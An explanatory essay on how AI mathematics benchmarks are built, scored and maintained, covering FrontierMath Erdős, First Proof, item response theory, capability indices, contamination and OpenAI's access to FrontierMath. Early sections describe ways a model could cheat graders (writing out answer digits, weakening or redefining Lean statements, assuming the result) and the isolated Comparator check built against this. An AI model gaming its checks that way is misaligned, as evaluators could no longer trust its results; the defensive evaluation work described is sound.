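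A match to many digits is good evidence that a formula is correct, but a formula can come very close to a value without being equal to it. For example, the number e raised to the power π√163 has 18 digits before the decimal point and differs from a whole number by less than a trillionth. HorizonMath therefore treats accepted formulas as conjectures until someone proves them. A model could also cheat by writing out the digits of the answer or calculating them numerically. The benchmark uses a language model to reject such answers, which reintroduces the fallible judgment that the automatic check was supposed to remove.

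Requiring a checkable object also limits the subject matter. Epoch AI's set leans towards combinatorics and number theory, and Epoch AI acknowledges that AI may be especially well suited to problems of this kind. A claim based on either set applies to finding constructions and formulas, but most research mathematics consists of proving general statements.

### Erdős's conjectures in Lean

A benchmark can also include general statements if it uses a proof language such as Lean. A mathematician or a program writes the conjecture in Lean, and the model has to write a proof of the conjecture or of its negation. Lean breaks the proof into elementary logical steps, and its kernel, a small central program, checks each one. Nobody needs to know the answer or understand the argument to confirm that the proof is correct.

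In FrontierMath Erdős, the model might still try to trick the checker by weakening the conjecture, redefining a term so that the statement becomes trivial, or adding the result as an assumption. Epoch AI therefore uses a separate program, Comparator, which holds its own copy of the statement. Comparator checks that the submission proves exactly that statement, using the standard definitions and only Lean's three usual axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. The model works in a different container with no network access and can't alter Comparator's copy.

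The Lean kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means what the mathematician meant. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. One of the problems concerned the "density" of a set, which has several technical meanings. The agent disproved the statement for one meaning and proved it for another, and a third version is still open. Adamczewski and Bloom count seven problems behind the nine statements, and count four of those seven as unambiguously resolved by the agent.

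Those 353 statements were the ones that volunteers had already translated into Lean, and they vary greatly in importance. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, some famous and some forgotten. Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues them, had criticised its use as a benchmark because many of the problems that AI solved were obscure and needed only slight changes to known techniques. FrontierMath Erdős is an attempt to choose the important problems before anyone solves them.

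Bloom selected 68 conjectures from the 652 problems on the site that were still open in August 2026. He required that a solution, positive or negative, merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person produced it, and interest many people in the field. He had no target number and set no upper limit on difficulty. Where a problem had several versions, he chose the one that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest.

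Bloom also tried to make the conjectures independent, so that solving one would not immediately solve another. He and Adamczewski admit that the independence is incomplete and that the list leans towards his own favourite topics as well as Erdős's. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Bloom and Adamczewski would be surprised if a single new insight solved all seven, but it would raise a model's score by ten percentage points. Another three conjectures give rival answers to the question of how many colours are needed to colour a plane so that points one unit apart always differ in colour. Proving which of 5, 6 or 7 is correct would settle all three and add more than four points.

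Selecting only open problems also screens out those that AI has already solved, although nobody chose which models did the screening. People had been trying AI systems on Erdős's problems since 2025, and Bloom could not include the ones those systems had already solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports his estimate that AI had solved three to five problems of this calibre before he made the list. If those problems were added back and counted as solved, along with the two that a model solved at launch, the share solved would be 7% to 10% instead of 3%. This higher figure is not a score for any model, because the earlier solutions came from various systems with unknown budgets. It shows how much a low launch score can depend on removing past successes.

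### Budget and launch scores

Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 to spend and 72 hours of working time. It can run programs and has an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. If every attempt uses its full budget, testing one model costs $20,400.

In the official launch results of 1 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, solved none. GPT-6 Astra disproved a conjecture about colouring infinite graphs, for $218, and proved one about the prime factors of sums, for $247. Including attempts outside the protocol, it solved five. By 29 October, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68.

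OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so Epoch AI metered its spending at an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half of GPT-6 Astra's. Epoch AI later recalculated the costs and applied the budget rule, counting only solutions that had cost at most $300. This excluded the model's disproof of Erdős's first problem, which dates from 1931, because it had cost $405. Including it would have raised the official score to 4%.

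A score of zero out of 68 is compatible with a success rate of up to about 4% on similar problems. If GPT-6 Astra and one of the other models were equally able, GPT-6 Astra would be the one to solve both problems a quarter of the time. If all five models were equally able, the chance would be 1 in 25, which makes it more likely that GPT-6 Astra has a real advantage. The set can't yet rank the other four.

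The scores also understate how often models can find a correct argument. Epoch AI gives the example of an OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, an Erdős problem about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The written argument took 18 pages, and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Most of that length came from a deep result that the paper could cite but that nobody had added to Lean's library. A model could solve such a problem and still run out of money before finishing the formal proof.

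### Weighing the designs

| | First Proof | FrontierMath: Open Problems and HorizonMath | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvability | People have proved a result for each problem, though sometimes a partial one | Both sets may contain impossible tasks; Epoch AI estimates 10–40% of its own | A proof or a disproof counts, so a task is impossible only if Lean's axioms can't settle it |
| Known difficulty | Authors describe the work it took them | Earlier attempts failed; in Epoch AI's set, editors also rate importance | Bloom's judgement, and in most cases decades of attempts |
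| Cost of grading | Two or three experts for every proof by every system | Very low per answer, after someone writes and tests the checks | Very low per answer, but the model has to write a formal proof |
| Breadth | Many fields, but only ten problems and short proofs | Constructions and formulas | General statements, mainly in Erdős's and Bloom's favourite fields |
| Contamination | The proof is secret until the test, but similar proofs may be public | No solution exists to memorise until someone finds one | The same, and evaluators can later exclude problems solved before a model's training ended |

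First Proof comes closest to testing the ordinary work of a research mathematician, which is mostly proving little-known results of moderate length. It also measures qualities that automatic checks ignore, such as whether a proof is readable and credits its sources. It can't produce a long series of comparable scores, because each batch of problems can't be reused after publication. FrontierMath Erdős has a better protocol for comparing successive models, as long as at least some models score above zero. FrontierMath: Open Problems is better suited to recording individual discoveries, especially where a Lean proof would be impractical.

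These builders all chose their problems by judgement, so none of their scores estimates the share of all research problems that a model can solve. Drawing conjectures at random from recent papers would come closer. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) takes this approach with OpenConjecture, a collection meant to represent mathematics "in the wild". A random sample represents a defined population, but it includes conjectures that few people care about, and builders still have to decide how to check the answers.

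Tsoukalas and colleagues' results show how much the solve rate depends on which problems are chosen. Their project resolved 9 of 353 Erdős statements (2.5%) and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences (9%), although both collections consisted of open problems written in Lean. Reporting either figure as the rate at which AI solves "open problems", without naming the collection, omits most of what determines it.

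Fields outside mathematics usually have no equivalent of Lean. The rubrics for the research problems in OpenAI's FrontierScience allow partial credit for answers that are too complicated to compare with a short key. But whoever writes a rubric has to anticipate what a good answer will contain. ProofCouncil's solution to the stochastic equation problem in First Proof took a different route from the authors' solution and established a stronger intermediate result. Three referees called it essentially flawless, but it might have earned few points under a rubric based on the authors' steps. For an unsolved question in biology or chemistry, nobody could write the full rubric in advance, and checking a proposed answer might require a laboratory experiment.

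## Covering the range of current model abilities

In 2026, the same models scored high on one FrontierMath set and close to zero on another. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4 and, according to The Decoder, 87% on Tiers 1 to 3, but it solved none of the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of those conjectures at launch, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4. OpenAI ran the Tier 4 test itself, and Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to part of it. Fable 5's 88% is therefore the more independent sign that Tier 4 has little room left to measure improvement.

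Neither the Tier 4 score nor the Erdős score narrows down a model's ability very much, because a far stronger model would also score near 100% on Tier 4 and a far weaker one would also score near zero on the Erdős set. Someone who saw only the Tier 4 scores might conclude that models have mastered research-level mathematics, or, from the Erdős scores alone, that they can hardly do any.

### How much one problem can show

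Designers of school and university exams have a standard model for this, called item response theory, in which an item is a single question. The theory places each test-taker's ability θ and each item's difficulty b on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The slope a controls how quickly the chance rises as ability passes difficulty.

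An item's information is a measure of how precisely an answer to it locates θ:

I = a²P(1 − P)

P changes with ability at the rate aP(1 − P), and a single right-or-wrong answer has variance P(1 − P). An item's information is the square of that rate divided by that variance. The information in a set is the sum over its items, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of that sum. The figures below use a = 1.

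| How much harder the item is than the model's level | Chance of solving it | Information | Items needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 1 unit | 27% | 0.197 | about 130 |
| 2 units | 12% | 0.105 | about 240 |
| 3 units | 4.7% | 0.045 | about 550 |
| 4 units | 1.8% | 0.018 | about 1,400 |

Problems that are too easy by the same amount are equally informative. Evaluators can therefore use a problem set mainly to measure models whose ability is within two or three units of the problems' difficulty.

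A steeper slope narrows the useful band. An item with a = 2 gives information of 1.0 when its difficulty matches the model's ability, four times as much as an item with a = 1, but only 0.01 when the two are three units apart. An item's total information across all ability levels equals a, so making a problem harder moves its information up the scale without increasing the total.

The formula assumes that scores can range from 0% to 100%. On four-option questions, guessing keeps scores from falling much below 25%. Errors in the answer key lower the highest score a model can get by answering correctly, as they did in the original FrontierMath. Both narrow the range over which models' scores can differ.

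### One model on three sets

GPT-6 Astra also solved seven of the ten unpublished research problems in First Proof's third batch. The table compares what the three sets show about the model, assuming a slope of 1 and equal difficulty within each set. OpenAI's 98% on Tier 4 is consistent with solving 40 of the 41 private problems.

| Problem set | Problems | Solved | Model's level compared with the problems | Information, at most |
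|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (version 2) | 41 | 40 | 3.7 units above | 1.0 |
| First Proof, third batch | 10 | 7 | 0.8 units above | 2.1 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 2 | 3.5 units below | 1.9 |

First Proof's ten problems give about as much information on this model as the 68 conjectures and twice as much as Tier 4, because their difficulty is closer to the model's ability. Running them cost $36, compared with roughly $20,000 for the Erdős set, but grading the five systems First Proof tested took thirty expert reviewers two days.

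Estimates of ability become unreliable when scores approach 0% or 100%. A score of 100% sets no upper limit on a model's ability, and a score of 0% sets no lower limit. GPT-6 Astra was one correct answer short of 100% on Tier 4. Error bars on the percentages don't reflect this problem, since they usually shrink near 0% and 100%, where uncertainty about ability grows.

Differences between models also disappear when scores are near zero. GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4, 13 points below Fable 5, but both scored zero on the Erdős set of 68 conjectures. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the two sets suggest that the conjectures are about 7.2 units harder than the Tier 4 problems. With that gap, the formula predicts that Fable 5 would solve 0.4 conjectures on average and GPT-5.5 0.2. Two scores of zero are therefore the most likely result, even though Fable 5 is clearly ahead on Tier 4.

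Problems within a set vary in difficulty. Epoch AI made further attempts on the conjectures with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and various setups and spending over $220,000 in total. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the model solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four. It solved problem 1 in two of four attempts, and problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each. Of the other 63 conjectures, 56 had two to five completed attempts each, 172 in total, and the model solved none of them.

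The repeated runs suggest that the model solves a couple of conjectures reliably, a few sometimes and most never, although an average of 3% could also come from a small chance of solving each one. Conjectures that a model always or never solves provide almost no information about its level, which is why the table's last column gives upper limits. The three conjectures that GPT-6 Astra solved only some of the time are probably the most useful in the set for measuring its ability.

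How hard a problem set is for a model also depends on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The score was 99.9% with a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps. The second run cost less ($19,000 instead of $26,000) and used a lower effort setting. OpenAI called the benchmark saturated in its announcement, which is true only with the second harness.

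### Spreading problems over a wider range

Benchmark builders can cover a wider range of model abilities by varying the difficulty of the problems, but each part of the range then gets fewer problems. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes this tradeoff for a set of 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the set is very sensitive to differences between models near that level and nowhere else, whereas questions of varied difficulty give it some sensitivity over a wide range but noisier results at each point.

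With a slope of 1, the formula shows that 1,000 questions at one difficulty give 250 units of information about a model at that level and 18 about a model four units stronger. Spreading the same questions evenly over ten units, centred on the original difficulty, gives 99 and 73. The standard error rises from 0.06 to 0.10 for the first model and falls from 0.24 to 0.12 for the second. A builder who expects models to improve quickly should spread the questions.

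Existing benchmarks differ in how wide a range of model ability they cover. Epoch AI rates models on its Capabilities Index, a scale set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, an earlier ARC set of visual puzzles. A model rated at 145.4 points should score 50% on either benchmark. For a model's score to go from 20% to 80%, its index rating has to rise by about 35 points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

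The highest score on the index rose by 16 points in 13 months, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. At that pace, the leading models would move through the range ARC-AGI covers in about 11 months and the range WeirdML covers in a little over two years. WeirdML's wider range keeps it useful for longer but also makes it separate models less sharply. Models at 140 and 150 points on the index should score 39% and 59% on WeirdML, compared with 25% and 72% on ARC-AGI.

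Scores may soon rise even on a problem set where models start at the very bottom. By late October 2026, 17 Erdős conjectures had been solved, many of them by proofs in OpenAI's release of over 700 that month.

### Joining benchmarks on one scale

No single set covers everything from early language models to those of 2026, but overlapping sets can do so together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the logistic formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and slope α:

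expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

They then fit the values that best reproduce the recorded scores. The method depends on models that were tested on more than one benchmark. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 1, and model B scores 80% on the easy one and 20% on the hard one. The hard benchmark must then be about 2.8 units harder. If model A scores 50% on the easy benchmark and model C scores 50% on the hard one, C is about 2.8 units more capable than A, even though A and C were never tested on the same benchmark.

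That conclusion depends entirely on B. If the hard benchmark contains many images and B is bad at reading them, the method will overestimate the benchmark's difficulty and therefore C's capability. More overlap reduces the influence of any one model, so Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer benchmark scores. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations.

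The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A capability of 2.6 can therefore be interpreted only by its distance from other models' capabilities.

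The main assumption is that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this is false but use it for simplicity. It still works fairly well. The predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40.

In a more demanding check, Ho and colleagues tested whether the combined scale predicts a measure outside it, the time horizons estimated by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long people need for the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. The researchers fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath explained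 more than the combined scale, at 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and it is easy to fit a line to so few.

Ho and colleagues think the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the scores on them lie on the flat bottom part of the curve. The Erdős set at launch would have been an extreme case, with four scores of 0% and one of 3%. Scores like these show that a benchmark is hard but give little idea of how hard.

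The current index estimates a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. With a slope of 1, an item with an expected score of 10% or 90% gives 0.09 units of information, about a third of the maximum, and items with more extreme expected scores give less. GPT-6 Astra's 98% on Tier 4 and 3% on the Erdős set would not count towards the four, but the index keeps all the scores of any model that qualifies.

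### Mathematics and software

Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the general index in September 2026 with 166 points, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. It also set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index. On the software engineering version, it scored 164, three points below Fable 5.1, so the general ranking would mislead someone choosing a model for programming.

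For these versions, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates the model's capability from the benchmarks in one domain. The estimate requires at least two scores. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* notes that a mathematics score above a model's general score means only that the model does better on mathematics benchmarks, relative to other benchmarks, than is usual for models. GPT-6 Astra's scores of 170 and 164 therefore don't show that it is better at mathematics than at programming by any human standard. The domain scores also can't show which field is advancing faster, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same pace as the general index.

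Three points is a modest difference. It would separate expected scores of about 42% and 58% on a benchmark of suitable difficulty with ARC-AGI's slope, and 47% and 53% on one with WeirdML's slope. Epoch AI's 90% interval for a comparable model, GPT-5.5 Pro, also extends about three points to either side of the estimate. The software gap is more believable because it fits an older pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude models did better on software than their general scores would predict. In 2025, Ho and colleagues had likewise found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which includes images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted, while Gemini models scored higher. Such gaps may come from a developer's priorities, or from tuning a model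 to a particular benchmark.

### How the mix of problems affects the ranking

When models have different strengths, the mix of problems can decide which one ranks first. If the general index is simplified to a weighted average in which software has a quarter of the weight, GPT-6 Astra's overall lead of 2 points over Fable 5.1 would combine a deficit of 3 points on software with a lead of about 3.7 on everything else. The two models would tie if software had 55% of the weight, and Fable 5.1 would lead above that.

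Such weights can arise without anyone choosing them. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double the weight their method gives to the same questions. They also think their 38 benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning. If several groups publish sets of competition mathematics problems and only one publishes a set on contract law, an index that includes them all will mostly reflect mathematical ability.

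Some benchmark builders choose which fields to cover according to what they want to learn. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe 206 tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covering eleven fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance and AI alignment. They deliberately left out government and real estate, and they criticise benchmarks that choose fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although they call it bad at software engineering.

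The selection of 206 tasks suits someone who wants to follow the most advanced uses of AI. A city council choosing a model for its own offices has a different target population, so it would learn more from a set based on ordinary occupations. The breadth also leaves few tasks in each field. If the tasks are spread evenly, each field has about 19, and one task changes a field's score by about 5 percentage points.

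A benchmark's overall score can hide opposite changes even within a single kind of work. Artificial Analysis (2026) tests models on simulated projects lasting several weeks, with many linked tasks and thousands of files. GPT-6 Astra rated about 90 points higher overall than its predecessor. Its analysis was better but its presentation was worse, and GPT-5.6 Sol still led on presentation.

### Choosing a smaller set for information

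A single attempt at a problem can cost up to $300, so evaluators have good reason to avoid problems that would add no information about the model. To choose problems, they first estimate each one's difficulty and slope (a) from the answers of many models. Then they roughly estimate the new model's level and select the problems with the highest item information at that level, a²P(1 − P), where P is the model's probability of answering correctly. An adaptive test repeats the selection after every answer, so a strong model quickly moves on to harder problems.

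Choosing questions near a model's level can greatly reduce the number needed. In the bank of 1,000 questions spread evenly over ten units of difficulty, a random 100 give about 10 units of information about a model in the middle of the range, while the 100 nearest the model's level give 24.5. Matching that would take nearly 250 random questions. For a model three units higher on the difficulty scale, however, the same 100 chosen questions give less than 5 units of information, while a random 100 would give almost 9. A subset chosen for today's leading models will therefore stop measuring newer models well sooner than the full bank will.

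A subset of questions chosen to match a model's level doesn't represent the whole bank, so the raw score on it can't be used as the score on the bank. A model two units above the middle would solve about 70% of the bank but about 50% of 100 questions chosen to match its level. Any other model would also solve about 50% of the questions chosen to match its own level. Evaluators have to estimate the model's ability from its result on the subset, then use that estimate to calculate its expected score on the whole bank.

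Selecting questions purely by information could also drop minority subjects altogether, a less visible loss. A question has a steep slope when success on it is closely related to success on the rest of the bank. If most of the bank is mathematics, questions on poetry or medical ethics will tend to have shallow slopes because they test something else. A question with a slope of 1.5 gives four times the information of one with a slope of 0.75, so the selection would favor the mathematics questions. The remaining questions would rank models efficiently, but on what most of the bank measures.

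Builders can keep the mix of subjects balanced by fixing the number of questions from each subject and choosing the most informative ones within it. They should also check the subset on models whose answers weren't used to select it. Some questions seem to separate stronger models from weaker ones sharply only by chance, and selecting for sharp separation favors these questions, so the subset usually turns out less informative than calculated.

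All of this requires each model's result on each question, but many benchmarks publish only averages, which is why Ho and colleagues fitted their curves to whole benchmarks. Builders of future sets could make such selections possible by releasing individual results, even if they keep the questions private.

### Evaluation on open-ended work

Even a well-chosen problem set contains only tasks that someone could define in advance and grade by a fixed rule. Open-world evaluation relaxes both conditions. The evaluator gives a model a substantial task from real work, with the tools it would normally have, and people judge the result and often read the record of what the model did.

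*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two models at the top of its index. Many readers would have expected better from models with high benchmark scores, but a top place in the index only means that a model ranks above other models. The finding may not apply to a law firm or a software company, because the standard is one research organisation's judgement of its own kind of work.

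Benchmarks can also understate models' abilities, as FrontierMath Erdős does because of the cost of writing proofs in Lean. Epoch AI therefore limits its conclusion from the 3% result to the harness and budget used. A single verified success outside the protocol, such as GPT-6 Astra's disproof of problem 1, shows that a model can solve a problem, whatever its official score.

Open-ended tasks are much less useful for estimating how often a model would succeed on similar work. They take a lot of work to judge, so evaluators can try only a few. Evaluators may also adjust the instructions or step in when a model gets stuck, and if they do this for one model and not another, the results are no longer comparable. A fixed problem set is better for comparing models under equal conditions, but a few open-ended tasks can show where its scores are likely to mislead. If models near the top of a benchmark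 keep failing at related real work, records of their attempts may show which skills the benchmark leaves out, such as working from vague instructions or noticing that a source is wrong. Benchmark builders can then write new problems that test those skills.

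## Maintaining a problem set after release

After a problem set is released, solutions appear online and end up in the text that developers collect for training. Developers also train models on similar problems and use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model. Meanwhile, the benchmark's builders find and correct errors. Two scores taken a year apart under the same benchmark name may therefore measure different things.

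### How exposure raises scores

AIME, an American mathematics competition, can be used to measure contamination because it has new problems every year. *MathArena* (2025) compares models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams, using the scores of students at the same percentile in each year to adjust for differences in difficulty. Most models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than expected from the student scores, and QwQ-32B-Preview scored nearly 60 points higher. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent competition whose problems are probably less common in training data.

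New problems sometimes resemble ones already online. A search found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME problems from 2025 and 1 of the 30 from HMMT. These were mostly easy problems and didn't affect the overall results. Keeping a problem private doesn't prevent this, because its author may not know about similar published work. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch AI reports that the problem's author had not known about the preprint.

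A developer can also raise a score without training on the problems, by testing several versions of a model and choosing the one that scores highest. If ten equally good versions have benchmark scores that vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best will score about 4.6 points above their average. An advantage due to chance in one run will disappear when the version is run again, but an advantage that comes from suiting these particular problems will persist until the developer tests the version on a new set.

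### Public and private problems

Publishing a set lets anyone run it and check the answers. FutureHouse and the HLE-Verified team could audit Humanity's Last Exam because its questions were public, whereas outsiders could not find most of the errors in FrontierMath. *MathArena* also objects that the owner of a private set can give some companies access and not others.

Keeping problems private also takes continuing effort. Testing a model on its developer's servers requires sending the developer the problems. Epoch AI avoided this for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 by running it through another company, Fireworks, but Fireworks had a very high error rate. Epoch AI therefore used only a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1 to 3 and retried each one until it ran. As a result, the model's score has a wider margin of error than the others.

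Humanity's Last Exam combines the two approaches. Phan and colleagues kept a private set to find out whether developers were tuning their models to the public one. A model may do much better on the public questions because of tuning, or because the builders corrected only those questions. A model that solves half of the questions with correct answer keys would score 45% on a set with 10% wrong keys and 40% on a set with 20%, assuming its answers never match a wrong key. To avoid mistaking a difference in errors for tuning, builders should split one pool of questions at random and check both parts equally carefully.

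### Who had access to FrontierMath

When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, it described the problems as unpublished and did not say that OpenAI was paying for them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored slightly over 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored less than 2%. Epoch AI updated its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its support, but the paper did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

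In January 2025, an Epoch AI contractor complained in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. The contractor said that the mathematicians had signed nondisclosure agreements and avoided email to keep the problems secret, and believed that most of them expected only Epoch AI to have the problems.

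Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied that Epoch AI had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with contributors. The contract had barred it from disclosing who was funding the benchmark or that OpenAI could see much of it. Epoch AI had told some mathematicians that an AI laboratory was paying, but not which one. Besiroglu also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Fortune (2025) reported the apology on 21 January.

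Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gave the full terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the statements and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch AI was still finalising and for which OpenAI would receive only the statements. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch AI had asked for permission to disclose the funding before the November announcement, but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

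The statement also said that the contract had always allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but not to name the company. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part.

The promise not to train on the problems left open whether OpenAI could use them to compare versions of a model during development. Several commenters on LessWrong saw this as a larger advantage than training on them. Nat McAleese, then at OpenAI, wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Outsiders could not check this. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said he personally believed the o3 score was legitimate, but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on held-out problems, which weren't ready.

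### What the held-out problems can test

By early 2026, OpenAI had more access to some parts of the benchmark than to others. The table covers the private problems in version 1 and gives the scores Epoch AI reported for each part. The figures for GPT-5.2 Pro come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Part of FrontierMath | Problems | What OpenAI had | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
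|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, shared | 237 | Statements and solutions | not reported | 52% |
| Tiers 1–3, held out | 53 | Statements only | not reported | 42% |
| Tier 4, shared | 28 | Statements and solutions | 18% | 25% |
| Tier 4, held out | 20 | Neither | 50% | 55% |

A model that had memorised the solutions OpenAI received would do better on the shared problems than on the held-out ones. In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the shared problems, but with only 53 held-out problems, the standard error of the difference is about 7.6 points. The gap would have to reach about 15 points to be distinguishable from chance.

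Even a larger gap could have an innocent explanation. The journalist Montti reported Glazer as saying that Epoch AI was choosing the held-out problems at random from a larger set that it would add to FrontierMath. These later problems were probably harder. If the 180 problems of November 2024 were 25% Tier 3 and the 300 of February 2025 were 40% Tier 3, then about 62% of the 120 added in between were Tier 3. A model that had seen none of the problems would probably do worse on a sample of the added ones.

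In Tier 4, the difference goes the other way. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 shared problems and 10 of the 20 held-out ones, which Epoch AI described as "no evidence of over-fitting". Epoch AI had reported a similar pattern for an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, which solved eight problems, five of them held-out. The models probably solved many of the same problems, so their results aren't independent.

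The simplest explanation is that the held-out Tier 4 problems were easier, or that fewer of them had wrong answer keys. In either case, the comparison could hide some overfitting. If a model with no exposure would have solved 10% of the shared problems and 50% of the held-out ones, a score of 18% on the shared problems would include 8 points from exposure but still be well below the held-out score.

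Models from other companies could serve as a control, because none of them had access to either part. If they averaged 15 points higher on the held-out problems than on the shared ones, that gap would reflect the difference in difficulty. An OpenAI model with a gap of only 5 points would then have gained about 10 points on the shared problems for some other reason. With 20 held-out problems, though, even an effect that large would be hard to distinguish from chance.

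OpenAI had the statements of the held-out problems in Tiers 1 to 3, so a good score on them would show only that the model didn't depend on the supplied solutions. A company with the statements could still pay mathematicians to solve the problems, run its own models on them many times and look for recurring answers, or write similar problems for training. The held-out Tier 4 problems are a stronger test because OpenAI had neither their statements nor their solutions. It could still have trained on problems of the same style, using the 28 Tier 4 problems it did have as a guide.

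*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. Anyone comparing OpenAI's models with other companies' models should therefore look for separate scores on the held-out problems.

### Replacing the problems regularly

Builders can avoid most secrecy by using problems too recent to be in the training data. MathArena began by testing models on new competitions and predicted in 2025 that the best models might soon solve nearly everything in them. It has since moved to research mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes three benchmarks made from recent papers. ArXivMath requires final answers, BrokenArXiv tests whether models notice that the statements they are told to prove are false, and ArXivLean requires proofs in Lean.

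The team makes a new edition of ArXivMath every month and retires it after three months. A model reads the abstracts of new papers and discards about 95% of them. It then reads each remaining paper in full, writes a question whose answer the paper establishes, and checks that the question is clear and doesn't give the answer away. A person reviews the result. One edition takes about $100 in model calls and a day of human review. If the reviewer were paid GPQA's rate of about $100 an hour for an eight-hour day, August's 57 questions would cost about $16 each, compared with $200 for a GPQA question.

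However, the team has to keep creating new editions and run all the models again on each one. It skipped July 2026 because it lacked the money to create and evaluate an edition. The source papers are public, so models have to work without internet access, which makes the test less like ordinary research. The editions are also small, so their scores are imprecise. At a score of 60%, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points on 57 questions and about 4 on the 157 questions in active editions.

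Dekoninck and colleagues compared models' scores on editions from before and after each model's release, and found them almost always very consistent. This suggests that the design limits contamination. It doesn't show that exposure is harmless, because developers usually stop collecting training data some months before a release, so many models could not have been trained on even the editions published shortly before their release. The 2024 AIME problems had been online for about a year when *MathArena* found inflated scores on them.

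Fresh problems can still become too easy. Over about a year, the expected performance of the best model on the active benchmarks rose from just under 20%, for GPT-5, to 80.6%, for GPT-6.1 Sol. In August 2026, the team began to favour questions that mathematicians had stated as open before the source paper answered them. Of that month's 57 ArXivMath questions, 25 were of this kind. The team also gave models tools for computation and ran each one in its recommended coding harness.

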